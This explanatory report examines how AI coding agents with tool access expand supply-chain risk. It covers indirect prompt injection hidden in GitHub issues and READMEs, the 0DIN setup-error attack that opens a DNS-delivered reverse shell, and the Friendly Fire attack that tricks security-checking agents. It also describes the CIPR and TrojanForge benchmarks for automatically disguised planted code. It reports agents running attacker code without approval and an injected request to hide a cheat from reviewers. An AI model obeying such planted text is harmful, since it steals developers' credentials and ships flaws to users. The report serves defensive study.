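# How AI coding agents with tool access widen the attack surface of software supply chains and developer environments

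## What coding agents do and how software supply chains work

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, using tools such as a file editor, a terminal and a web browser. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and, if necessary, installs code that other people wrote. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known.

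A software supply chain is the code, packages, tools, accounts and build systems used to produce a piece of software. Hardly any modern program is written by a single team. A web application may contain hundreds of packages written by people its developers have never met, and a harmful change to one of them can reach everyone who uses the application.

Coding agents work near the start of that chain, on the machines where people write software and in the systems that build it. They usually act with the developer's own permissions, and much of what they read comes from strangers. A sentence in a stranger's file can therefore lead an agent to run a command on a developer's laptop, and that command can introduce a flaw into a product that thousands of people install.

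### One task, step by step

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. The harness, which is the program around the model, does this by running the model's tool calls. It also supplies the model's context (all the text the model has to work from at a given moment) and enforces permissions. Claude Code is a harness, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer that gives Claude models their tools and manages their context.

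In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) follows one small job through Codex. The user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a project.

1. The harness assembles the context. First come a system message, definitions of the available tools and general instructions for the model. Next come a description of the sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach), rules on when to ask the user for permission, any standing guidance from the user or the project, and the name of the current folder. The user's request goes last.
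2. The model answers in one of two ways. It can write a final message to the user, or it can produce a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it requests a command that prints the README.
3. The harness applies its permission rules and runs the command. The model has executed nothing itself.
4. The harness adds the command's output to the context and sends the whole of it back to the model.
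5. The model answers again, perhaps with an edit to the file, and the loop repeats until it produces a message without a tool call, such as a note that the diagram is in place.

Bolin points out that one request can set off hundreds of these rounds. Each new prompt contains the entire previous one, so a line from a file the agent opened in the third round is still there in the ninetieth. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that this may remove detailed instructions from early in the session, and advises users to keep lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, one of the instruction files a harness loads as standing guidance.

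The sandbox in Bolin's example covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Users can add other tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Those servers have to enforce their own limits.

Anthropic's example of a typical job is a request to fix failing tests. Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Outside material enters this process in two ways. The model reads error messages and source files as text, and running the tests executes whatever code they contain. A test that deletes a folder will do so regardless of how well the model reasons.

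### Instructions and data in one stream

When the model in Bolin's example produces its second answer, its context contains OpenAI's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a README. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for fragments of text. The README opens with a command for installing Codex. The command is meant for human readers, and a competent model does not run it, but nothing in the format stops a model from treating such a command as part of its task.

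Labels help to some extent. In the interface that Codex uses, each item in the initial prompt has a role, ranked here from most to least weight: system, developer, user, assistant. The harness also marks a tool's output as output. But the labels enter the same sequence as everything else. A model learns in training to give them weight, but it doesn't always do so, and an attacker needs only the cases where it fails. Codex also gives some outside text, a project's standing guidance, the same "user" role as the user's typed request.

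Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model, as when a visitor gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the agent reads for some other reason, such as a README, code comment, error message, web page or bug report. The indirect form is the main worry on a developer's laptop, because the user usually owns the machine and has no wish to attack it.

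Suppose a developer asks an agent why a package will not install. The agent opens the package's documentation, which contains a paragraph addressed to AI assistants. The paragraph claims that the fix requires sending a configuration file to an address for diagnosis. If the model treats this as part of its task, its next tool call sends the file to the attacker, and the harness does not distinguish that call from any other.

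The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, so the documentation it needs to read arrives in the same input as its instructions.

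### From a maintainer's laptop to the user

A small package that formats dates, for example, has a maintainer, the person responsible for it. The maintainer writes the code on a laptop and uploads each change to a repository, a shared store of the project's files and their history, on a service such as GitHub. Other people can propose changes there, and the maintainer decides which to accept.

An accepted change typically starts the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes the code. The machine that executes the pipeline, called the runner, fetches the repository, downloads the other packages that the date formatter needs, runs the tests and builds the finished package. Publishing requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account or service. The runner uses the credential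 to upload the new version to a package registry, a public library of packages. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, and Python developers mostly use PyPI.

Once a package is in the registry, it spreads without further effort by the maintainer. A developer at a bank, for example, lists it as a dependency of the bank's app. A program called a package manager downloads it along with its dependencies and their dependencies, so one line in a file can bring in dozens of packages. Many projects accept any sufficiently recent version, so they can pick up a new release the next time somebody builds them. Developers can prevent this by pinning the dependency, which means fixing it to one exact version or commit. Some package managers also let a package run its own script during installation, before anyone has used the package. Finally, the bank's pipeline builds the app and sends an update to customers'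 phones.

The customers trust the bank, and the bank trusts the registry. The registry accepts anything uploaded with a valid token, which is stored on a runner or a laptop. An attacker who gets the token can publish a harmful version, and the bank will fetch it without the attacker having to breach the bank's security.

### Why developers were targets before AI

The attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, is the standard example of a software supply chain attack. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into the company's network and installed a program on the system that built its Orion software. When a build began, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. A reviewer reading the source code in the repository would have found nothing wrong.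 SolarWinds signed the compromised software with its own certificate and shipped it as a routine update in the spring of 2020.

As many as 18,000 customers installed the compromised update. The attackers then broke into a much smaller group, including about nine US federal agencies. The attack was not publicly known until December, when the security firm FireEye, itself a victim, disclosed it. The customers had followed security advice by promptly installing signed updates from their supplier.

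Few intrusions of this kind require state backing. Developers also attract ordinary thieves, partly because they routinely run unfamiliar code and partly because of what their computers hold.

| On a typical developer's machine | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source code, including private projects | Search it for flaws and for passwords that someone left in it |
| Cloud keys | Read or delete a company's data, or run servers at its expense |
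| Registry tokens | Publish a new version of a package under the maintainer's name |
| SSH keys, which open remote servers and repositories | Log in to those servers or upload changes to the code |
| Logged-in sessions in browsers and command-line tools | Act as the developer, often with no need for a password or second factor |

Many of these credentials are stored in ordinary files, which a program running under the developer's account can generally read. Coding agents add another such file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result of a session to a plaintext file in the user's home folder so that users can resume or rewind their work. Any password that a command printed during the session may well be in that file too.

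### How many developers use coding agents

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. At work, 39% used Claude Code, up from 18% in January, while 21% used GitHub Copilot and 16% used Codex, up from 3%.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives a lower number. In its April 2026 survey, 37% of respondents used AI agents daily at work, up from 14% the year before. The figure for developers alone was 40%, so the inclusion of students, academic researchers and executives explains little of the gap. The later date of the JetBrains survey probably accounts for some of it, and the two companies reach different people. Both surveys show fast growth, and daily use is common even by the lower figure.

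Developers who use agents often may still give them only small jobs, so JetBrains asked in *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) what share of their work code from the past month had been generated entirely by agents. ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026) reported an average of about 47%. The figure is rough because respondents chose from bands and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. About 22% of developers left more than 80% of their code to agents. This group made up 25% of developers with at least six years' experience and 18% of those with one or two. The difference matters for security because experienced developers are more likely to have permission to publish a release or change a live system.

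Not all users of coding agents are developers anymore. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, and about 20% of them were knowledge workers who mostly made things like reports, spreadsheets and presentations, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). That works out to about a million people outside software development with an agent that can run commands, and many of them have probably never had to judge whether a command is safe. By the end of September, OpenAI counted over 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many used Codex.

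## What changes when an agent holds a developer's permissions

A coding agent asked to fix a typo has access to cloud keys and a registry token because the developer does, even though nobody decided that the task should include that access. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program picks up from its surroundings regardless of its task.

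### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they stand to gain. Goel's threat model assumes that the agent makes mistakes but has no malicious aims, and that the machines and services around it work as designed. The attacker cannot alter the agent's code or break into the computer it runs on, and can only write something that the agent will read.

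*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) also lists attackers with more access than an outsider. Some are employees or people using an employee's stolen account. Others control an outside service that the agent calls, or have tampered with a package, a plugin or the model itself. The outsider still deserves the most attention, because anyone can be one.

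Outsiders can write to only some parts of a GitHub project. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so a malicious README mainly threatens visitors. But anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request), and the agents that read it often belong to the maintainers. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks in issues, comments and pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project), and 39 of these were in issues.

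Nineteen of those attackers tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. Sixteen tried to make the agent do an unrelated task for them, such as rating the attacker's own projects favourably. The other eight tried to manipulate the agent's verdict, for example by telling a screening agent that somebody had already approved the issue.

An attacker may also be targeting other repositories or software further along the supply chain. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who gets an assistant to write a patch that is harmless in its own repository but creates a vulnerability in other software that later uses the code. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, summarises a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an attacker took over a live session with a coding assistant at a software company. The assistant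 recommended a poisoned package, which stole GitHub tokens, and a worm then spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the term to a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to its home folder so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

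Hardy points out that the compiler's code was originally correct. It became unsafe when the company added the extra permission, because the compiler then had authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate. His remedy was to give the compiler a separate permission for each file, tied to that file's purpose. It would then write debugging output only with permission that came from the user.

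That remedy suits a program whose code specifies in advance which file it opens for which purpose. A coding agent decides its next step from a single stream of text that combines its user's words with those of any number of strangers. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He advises designers to treat a successful injection as if it gave the attacker the agent's tools.

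One proposed rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is practical for a system that sorts incoming email. But a coding agent that had just read a stranger's bug report would have only the stranger's permissions, which might let it post a comment but not fix the bug.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns users that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. His example is an MCP server for GitHub that had all three. It could read public issues, which strangers can file, read the user's private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private data.

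An agent on a developer's laptop usually meets all three conditions once it has a terminal and an internet connection. The advice that follows from the test is to remove at least one of them. If the agent can't send data out, for example, an injected instruction can still make it read a password file, but the attacker never receives the contents.

The trifecta is a test for theft, but software can be harmed in other ways. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, 24 were not attempts to steal secrets. In one, the owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players asked for. A player requested a new command that would also secretly award that player a million points with each use. The player told the agent to keep this part secret during review and to disguise the code if necessary. An agent could do this with no private data and no outside connection beyond its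 ordinary pull request.

### Counting the paths through one task

Suppose someone files an issue asking the developer at the bank to move the bank's app to a new version of the date formatter, fix whatever breaks, and open a pull request. The developer reads the package's release notes, installs the new version and runs the tests. One test fails, and the developer finds the reason in a forum answer.

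An agent can do the same job, with an MCP server to connect it to GitHub. Assume that it has no sandbox and that nobody approves its individual commands. It then has five powers:

- reading files, including those that hold credentials
- changing files
- running commands
- sending data over the internet
- uploading code and opening pull requests in the developer's name

A path exists here if material from one party can lead to the use of one power without a person approving that particular action.

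| Party | What enters the task | Paths by hand | Paths with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who filed the issue | Text | 0 | 5 |
| Colleagues who wrote the app | Text and code | 5 | 5 |
| Maintainer of the date package | Text and code | 5 | 5 |
| Authors of the packages it depends on | Text and code | 5 | 5 |
| Author of the forum answer | Text | 0 | 5 |
| Developer of the MCP server | Text and code | Not involved | 5 |
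| **Total** | | **15** | **30** |

Three parties have all five powers even when the developer works by hand, because their code runs under the developer's account. The agent gives them a second way to use those powers, through text it reads, but the totals don't include this. The table also leaves out the company behind the model and the harness, which would add five paths to the agent's column.

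Automation alone does not explain the difference, because bots such as Dependabot and Renovate already open pull requests for outdated dependencies. *YUL* (2026) discusses these bots as the established way to automate updates. They follow fixed rules, so a sentence in the release notes cannot make them do a different task.

The doubling depends on how one counts. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. With 39 people in place of the two package rows, the totals become 200 by hand and 215 with an agent, an increase of only 7.5%. But access to the new rows is much easier to get. An attacker can get text into the task by opening an issue, while getting code into it requires taking over a maintainer's account or getting a harmful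 package among the app's dependencies.

The number of these possible routes doesn't measure how likely an attack is. Most text contains no attack, and the model may ignore an attack it reads. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. They looked only for hidden text, so including injections in plain view would raise that rate. The danger is also uneven, since 19 of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

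### Developers have always run strangers' code

One objection is that none of this needed AI. Installing a package or building a project has long meant running strangers' code, and attackers have long exploited this. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2016 experiment in which Tschacher counted, over two weeks, 45,334 installations of packages with deliberately misspelled names.

Fake job interviews work on the same principle. Microsoft's *Contagious interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026) describes attackers who pose as recruiters and ask candidates to download and run a project, which installs a backdoor. In some cases, the candidate only had to open the folder in the editor Visual Studio Code and click to trust its author. In *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer* (2026), the developer Roman Imankulov describes receiving such a project. Its backdoor would have started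 during the normal installation of the project's dependencies, before he ran the app.

The objection is right about code execution, since a malicious package can steal a developer's keys without an agent. Agents do change three other things.

**Plain text can lead to action.** A bug report used to be harmless unless it persuaded a person to act. Now it can steer a program that already has permission to act, and the maintainer may never see the instructions, because GitHub does not display HTML comments. Text is also harder to screen than malware. In Bagmar and Saraf's threat model, the attacker edits only a project's setup documentation so that the agent fetches a harmful package from somewhere else. The repository contains no malicious code for a scanner to find.

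When an agent runs commands without approval, it removes the pause in which a developer may notice a misspelled package name or an unfamiliar web address. Jha and colleagues describe levels of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, the agent runs commands and a person approves each one, or at least the risky ones. At level 4, the person sees only the finished result, such as a pull request, and by then any harmful command has already run. Everyday use is moving in that direction. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that auto mode, in which the harness runs commands it classifies as safe without asking, is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team plans. The loss of the pause is easy to overrate, though, because it did not protect the people who installed Tschacher's misspelled packages, and Bagmar and Saraf claim only that it sometimes helps.

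**One attack can work on many users of the same agent.** Malicious packages have always reached many machines at once, but a trick that depended on someone's judgement had to fool a different person each time. Bagmar and Saraf ran 72 combinations of agent and attack ten times each, and in 56 of them all ten runs ended the same way. An attacker can therefore test an attack on a popular agent and have a fair idea of how it will work on other users. Results would vary more among real users, because the study's runs all began with the same request and a clean setup. Consistency can also help defenders. Every agent in the study refused, in every run, to install a package that an error message had suggested.

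### Agents that catch what people miss

Agents can also find malicious code that a person has overlooked. *Almost Fell for a Fake Job Opportunity on LinkedIn* (2025) describes a developer who read every file in a small project from a supposed recruiter and saw nothing wrong. The developer then asked the agent in the editor Cursor to look for anything malicious. The agent stopped partway twice, but eventually pointed to a configuration file where the attacker had hidden the harmful code off screen, at the end of a very long line. Imankulov gave an agent only tools for reading files, on a disposable rented server, and it flagged the backdoor within seconds.

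The compromise of LiteLLM, a Python package for working with language models, is a more mixed example. On March 24, 2026, Cursor started an MCP server on an engineer's laptop, which pulled in a poisoned version of LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the investigation that followed. Claude Code first attributed the suspicious processes to a runaway coding session rather than malware. The engineer kept pressing, the agent found the malicious file, and a warning went out within 72 minutes of the attacker's upload. By then the malware had already run and may have sent off the engineer's credentials.

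People tend to write up the occasions when this works, and in the two recruiter cases the developer had asked the agent to look for problems. An agent given a different task may not check. When Bagmar and Saraf asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to set up a project that used an untrusted package source, it installed the malicious package in all ten runs. When asked afterwards for a quick security review, it identified the package every time. Some models check without being asked. Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded the same package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that collected passwords and keys, and refused to continue.

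It is unknown whether agents fall for these attacks more often than people do. Bagmar and Saraf ran no human baseline, and nobody seems to have published a controlled test that gives developers and agents the same poisoned projects. The evidence about people is indirect. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which several developers missed a common, easily spotted vulnerability, while many of those who knew the code contained one could find it, a pattern much like Sonnet's behaviour.

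In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) directly compared ordinary dependency choices made by agents and people. Across 117,062 dependency changes, agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. However, the agents and people were working on different changes, and an old version with a known flaw is a different problem from a package that an attacker has planted.

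## Poisoned repositories

A poisoned repository contains code or instructions that an attacker has designed to take effect during ordinary work. People usually download an unfamiliar project to install, test or change it, and any of these steps can compromise the machine. The attacker may have created the project, persuaded its maintainers to accept a harmful change, or taken over the account of someone who can edit it.

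### Planted code and planted instructions

Planted code runs as part of the project's normal processes, such as its installation scripts or tests. An agent's judgement helps only if the agent reads the code first and decides not to run it.

Planted instructions are text, such as a README paragraph that recommends running a script. They have no effect until a person or an agent acts on them.

Planted code, unlike planted instructions, would harm a developer who ran the project's usual commands without reading anything. Attackers can also combine the two, using text to lead the agent to a file whose code does the damage.

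### A setup error that hands over the machine

A demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, works in this combined way. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe how a request to get a newly downloaded project running gave an attacker control of the developer's computer. The attack, which 0DIN published on 25 June, unfolds as follows:

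1. Claude Code reads the project's setup notes and installs the packages they list.
2. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error. The message explains that the project needs initialising and gives the command for it.
3. Claude Code runs that command, as many developers would.
4. The command starts a setup script. The script looks up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and runs the contents of the record as a command.
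5. The attacker controls the record, which contains a command that opens a reverse shell. This is a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's, through which the attacker can type commands with the developer's permissions.

The developer sees two messages in the terminal, one that setup has begun and one that the environment is ready. Meanwhile, the attacker can copy cloud keys or install a backdoor for later. The attacker can also change the attack at any time by editing the DNS record, which leaves no trace in the project's history.

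Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the repository contains no malicious code, which is true in the narrow sense that the reverse shell is stored elsewhere. The repository does contain a script that runs whatever text an outside server returns, and a careful reviewer could reject the repository for that reason alone. But the reviewer could not find out what the server would return on another day.

A developer who followed the error message by hand would have lost control of the machine in the same way. Claude Code responded to the error by running the suggested fix, without anyone reading the script. How often it would do so is unclear, because Hall and Engelbrecht do not report a success rate, the model or the permission settings. They recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script downloads. This would help, although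 the server could return harmless code for the preview and malicious code when the command runs.

### An attack on agents that check for attacks

An AI coding agent can run an attacker's program even when the user asks it to check a library for security problems. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, showed this in a demonstration called Friendly Fire, published on 8 July 2026.

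The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. A new paragraph in the README recommended running a security script before proposing changes to the project. The script referred to well-known checking tools, but it also started a compiled program that contained the attack. The researchers had disguised this program as the compiled version of a harmless source file next to it. Geopy's own code used none of these files, so a developer who only installed the library and ran its tests would have been safe.

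The user asked the agent only to perform security testing on the folder. The agent read the README, examined the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them without asking for approval. The attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It also worked on Codex with GPT-5.5 in auto-review, a similar mode in which a classifier decides on requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and did not have to change it for the other three.

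In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 found that the program did not match its supposed source. Both ran the program anyway, so better detection alone would not have been enough to stop them in these runs.

The AI Now Institute reports that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but does not say how many attempts failed. According to The Hacker News (2026), nobody had reported its use outside the laboratory, the test setup ran the command without a sandbox, and users had to switch on the two modes themselves. This last requirement now limits the attack less, because auto mode is the default on several Claude Code plans.

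Cruder attacks can fail. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction for AI agents to delete the project's tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not.

The institute concludes that better models cannot fix the problem. It advises against giving untrusted material to any agent that can run code or reach sensitive systems, which would rule out much ordinary work with open-source software. The demonstration shows that one attack can work on four models from two companies, which is not enough to establish that every future model will fail. Versions of the attack that used instruction files, which agents tend to trust more than a README, also worked.

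### Why running tests is riskier than fixing a bug

Estimating how often such attacks work requires many runs, including the failures. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report such runs from a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). They planted code in 20 popular projects, including React and axios, to send the contents of a system file to an outside server. In half of the runs, the code was directly in a file the task involved. In the other half, that file called a script in a deeper folder.

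Combining these 40 cases with four tasks, four styles of request and three levels of added guidance gave 1,920 runs. Each run used Codex with GPT-5.4, which could run any command without approval. An attack counted as successful only if a stand-in server received the file. A separate language model read each transcript to judge whether the agent had warned the user or refused to continue. Three runs produced no usable result.

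| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% |

Zhu and colleagues call the gap between tasks 4.5-fold. Their own rates give a larger one, since 45.5 divided by 8.6 is about 5.3.

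The rate is low for bug fixes most likely because an agent fixing a bug reads and edits selected files and often never runs the poisoned one. The agent raised an alert in only 1.3% of bug-fix runs, so vigilance does not explain the low rate. The location of the planted code does not explain the gap either, since it was in a test file for both tasks. The developer stays safe by luck, and the planted code is still there for the next person who runs all the tests.

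The difference between running tests and installing the project is harder to interpret because the planted code for installation was in a build configuration file rather than in a test file. The researchers think that agents inspect configuration files for problems but treat test files as tools for the job. In one pair of runs on axios, the agent found a suspicious step when asked to install the project and gave a warning before anything ran. When asked to run the tests, it executed the poisoned test setup and kept fixing and rerunning the tests without mentioning the planted code.

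Among runs without added guidance in which the agent had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of installations, so overlooking the file is not the main cause. This result fits the researchers' explanation, but it fits equally well with the possibility that the same code looks more suspicious in a configuration file.

### Vague requests and security rules

The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Attacks succeeded in 20.5% of runs with very short, underspecified requests and in 25.8% with the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations for this difference. In their main results, they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and find the poisoned files. In their case study and abstract, they argue that it makes the agent do less and stop before reaching the planted code.

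The second explanation fits the data better. More thorough exploration should have produced more alerts, but the alert rate fell from 12.7% to 10.6%. The agent read the poisoned file about as often as before but completed fewer tasks, 54.7% instead of 62.3%. In one example, the standard request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands. The terse request led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, and the agent never reached the tests that contained the attack.

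Writing vaguely is therefore a poor way to stay safe. Agents completed the task without a successful attack in 40.5% of runs with terse requests and 42.5% with standard ones. The drop in attacks could also be due to chance, because it is only weakly significant (p = 0.036) and is one of three comparisons with the standard wording.

Security rules had a clearer effect on warnings than on attacks. Some runs gave the agent skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, and others added explicit rules, such as not to run unverified code. The alert rate was 10.1% with skills alone and 14.8% with skills and rules. Attacks succeeded in 25.5% of runs with skills alone, 22.3% with skills and rules, and 22.6% with no added guidance. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap. The researchers attribute this to many warnings coming during or after the harmful command. They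 propose that an alert should automatically block execution, since a warning that comes after a password is stolen mainly helps the user identify which password to replace.

The team repeated the experiment with other agents, without added guidance. GPT-5.5 in Codex did no better than GPT-5.4, with attacks succeeding in 23.0% of runs. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 6.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Running tests was the riskiest task in all four combinations of model and harness.

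These lower rates may partly reflect unfinished tasks. The paper's inventory lists no completed tasks among 610 Claude Code runs, and fewer completed tasks for OpenCode than for Codex. Either the completion check was faulty or the agents often stopped early, in which case they would have run less of the planted code.

### When the attacker can practise

The attack code in CIPR was a simple, publicly documented command. A determined attacker would adapt it to the project and test it on a popular agent before publishing anything. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents TrojanForge, a system that automates this process.

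TrojanForge first runs the target agent on a clean copy of a project to find out which code a given task executes. A second agent ranks the locations in that code by how suspicious a security reviewer would find them, and TrojanForge plants the attack in the least suspicious ones. It then tests the poisoned project on the target agent. If the attack fails, TrojanForge analyses the transcript and revises the disguise, for up to three rounds of four versions each.

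The study used 136 clean repositories, divided evenly among Codex, Claude Code, OpenClaw and a DeepSeek harness. Attempts to add four kinds of attack succeeded 384 times out of 536, or 71.6%. Overall success rates ranged from 64.7% for Claude Code to 75.0% for the DeepSeek harness.

As a baseline, the researchers planted attacks at random places, with one attempt each, and tested them on the DeepSeek harness. These attacks stole data in 2.9% of repositories (one in 34) and never deleted files. On the same tasks, TrojanForge stole data in 76% of repositories and deleted files in 44%.

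Some of this difference arises because TrojanForge had up to twelve tries per repository, while the baseline had one. Producing the 384 successful repositories took 3,855 trials, about ten for each. Two intermediate versions show that the choice of place also matters. One revised its disguises but chose at random among the places the task would reach, and the other chose its places carefully but never revised. Both did worse than the full system.

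An attacker can test poisoned repositories in private and discard the ones that fail, so the victim encounters only the version that worked. An agent that catches most clumsy attacks therefore gives defenders only limited reassurance.

### Attacks that work on other agents

The 384 poisoned repositories became a benchmark called TrojanBench. Yang and colleagues replayed them on 12 models across the four harnesses to see whether an attack designed for one agent would work on others.

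| Attacker's aim | Success when TrojanForge built the attack | Success on other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 56% | 59% |
| Delete data | 55% | 63% |
| Replace security settings | 79% | 44% |
| Add a backdoor | 96% | 36% |

Stealing and deleting files were the hardest aims to achieve, but they transferred best. One plausible reason is that only the best disguises survived the first stage. Both aims also rely on generic operations, while a backdoor has to fit the project's own login code and depends more on how a particular agent works.

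Attacks that had worked on a cautious agent were especially likely to work on others. Data theft attacks built against Claude Code succeeded on the other harnesses 78.6% of the time on average, while those built against the other harnesses succeeded on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time. The team also tested 20 of the repositories on two commercial agents that had not been used to develop the attacks, which succeeded 90% of the time on WorkBuddy and 75% on Dumate.

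Changing the model within the same harness shifted the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness around the same model shifted it by at most 9.1 points. Yang and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a safe model first and a harness second.

In other experiments, the harness mattered more. In CIPR, the success rate for GPT-5.4 was about three times as high in Codex as in OpenCode. Bagmar and Saraf found that one model caught an attack in all ten runs with one harness but in only nine of 30 with another, with nothing else changed. A probable reason for the disagreement is that the TrojanBench experiments gave all four harnesses the same tool protocol, which removes some of the differences between them. It is too early to advise looking only at the model.

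The results also bear on the AI Now Institute's claim that better models will not solve the problem. On matched tests, the average attack success rate fell from 55.7% for GLM-5.2 to 28.4% for GLM-5.3, so a newer model can make a considerable difference. But improvement isn't guaranteed, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than the smaller V4-Flash. Even the lowest overall rate for any tested combination, which both Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 reached, was 25.5%.

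### A benchmark of successes has no base rate

TrojanBench contains the 384 attacks that worked on at least one agent and leaves out the 152 attempts that failed. Of the attacks it includes, 25.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 5. The rate would probably be lower for a random sample of attacks, which would include many weak ones.

The selection is useful for comparing models because each faces the same difficult cases, but a model is at a disadvantage on repositories that TrojanForge developed to attack it. The benchmark records a 100% attack success rate for these cases, because each repository was included only if its attack had succeeded against that model.

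CIPR includes its failed attacks, so 45.5% is an actual success rate for the attack, tasks and agent it tested. But every repository in CIPR is poisoned too, and neither benchmark measures how often developers encounter poisoned repositories in ordinary work. Estimating the real risk also requires that rate.

### How small risks add up over many tasks

The two quantities can be combined in a simple formula. Let q be the share of a developer's tasks that take place in poisoned repositories, a the attack success rate in such a repository, and n the number of tasks. The chance that a given task leads to a compromise is q × a, so the chance that it does not is 1 − qa. If the tasks are independent, the chance of getting through all n of them safely is (1 − qa)^n. The probability of at least one compromise is therefore:

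P = 1 − (1 − qa)^n

Suppose that one task in 1,000 takes place in a poisoned repository (q = 0.001) and that the developer gives an agent 1,000 tasks over a year, or about four per working day. If the developer only asks the agent to run tests, a = 0.455 and each task has a 0.0455% chance of leading to a compromise. The chance of at least one compromise over the year is then about 37%. If the developer only asks it to fix bugs, a = 0.086 and the chance over the year is about 8%.

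These percentages depend heavily on q, which is only an assumption:

| Assumed share of tasks in poisoned repositories (q) | 1,000 test runs | 1,000 bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 0.9% |

The independence assumption is also unrealistic because developers return to the same projects. If the 1,000 tasks are split evenly among ten repositories, and each repository has a one in 1,000 chance of being poisoned throughout the year, the chance that any of the ten is poisoned is about 1%. The total risk therefore cannot exceed about 1%, compared with 37% in the independent case. The type of task also matters less, because 100 attempts in a poisoned repository would probably be enough for an attack to succeed even at 8.6% per attempt.

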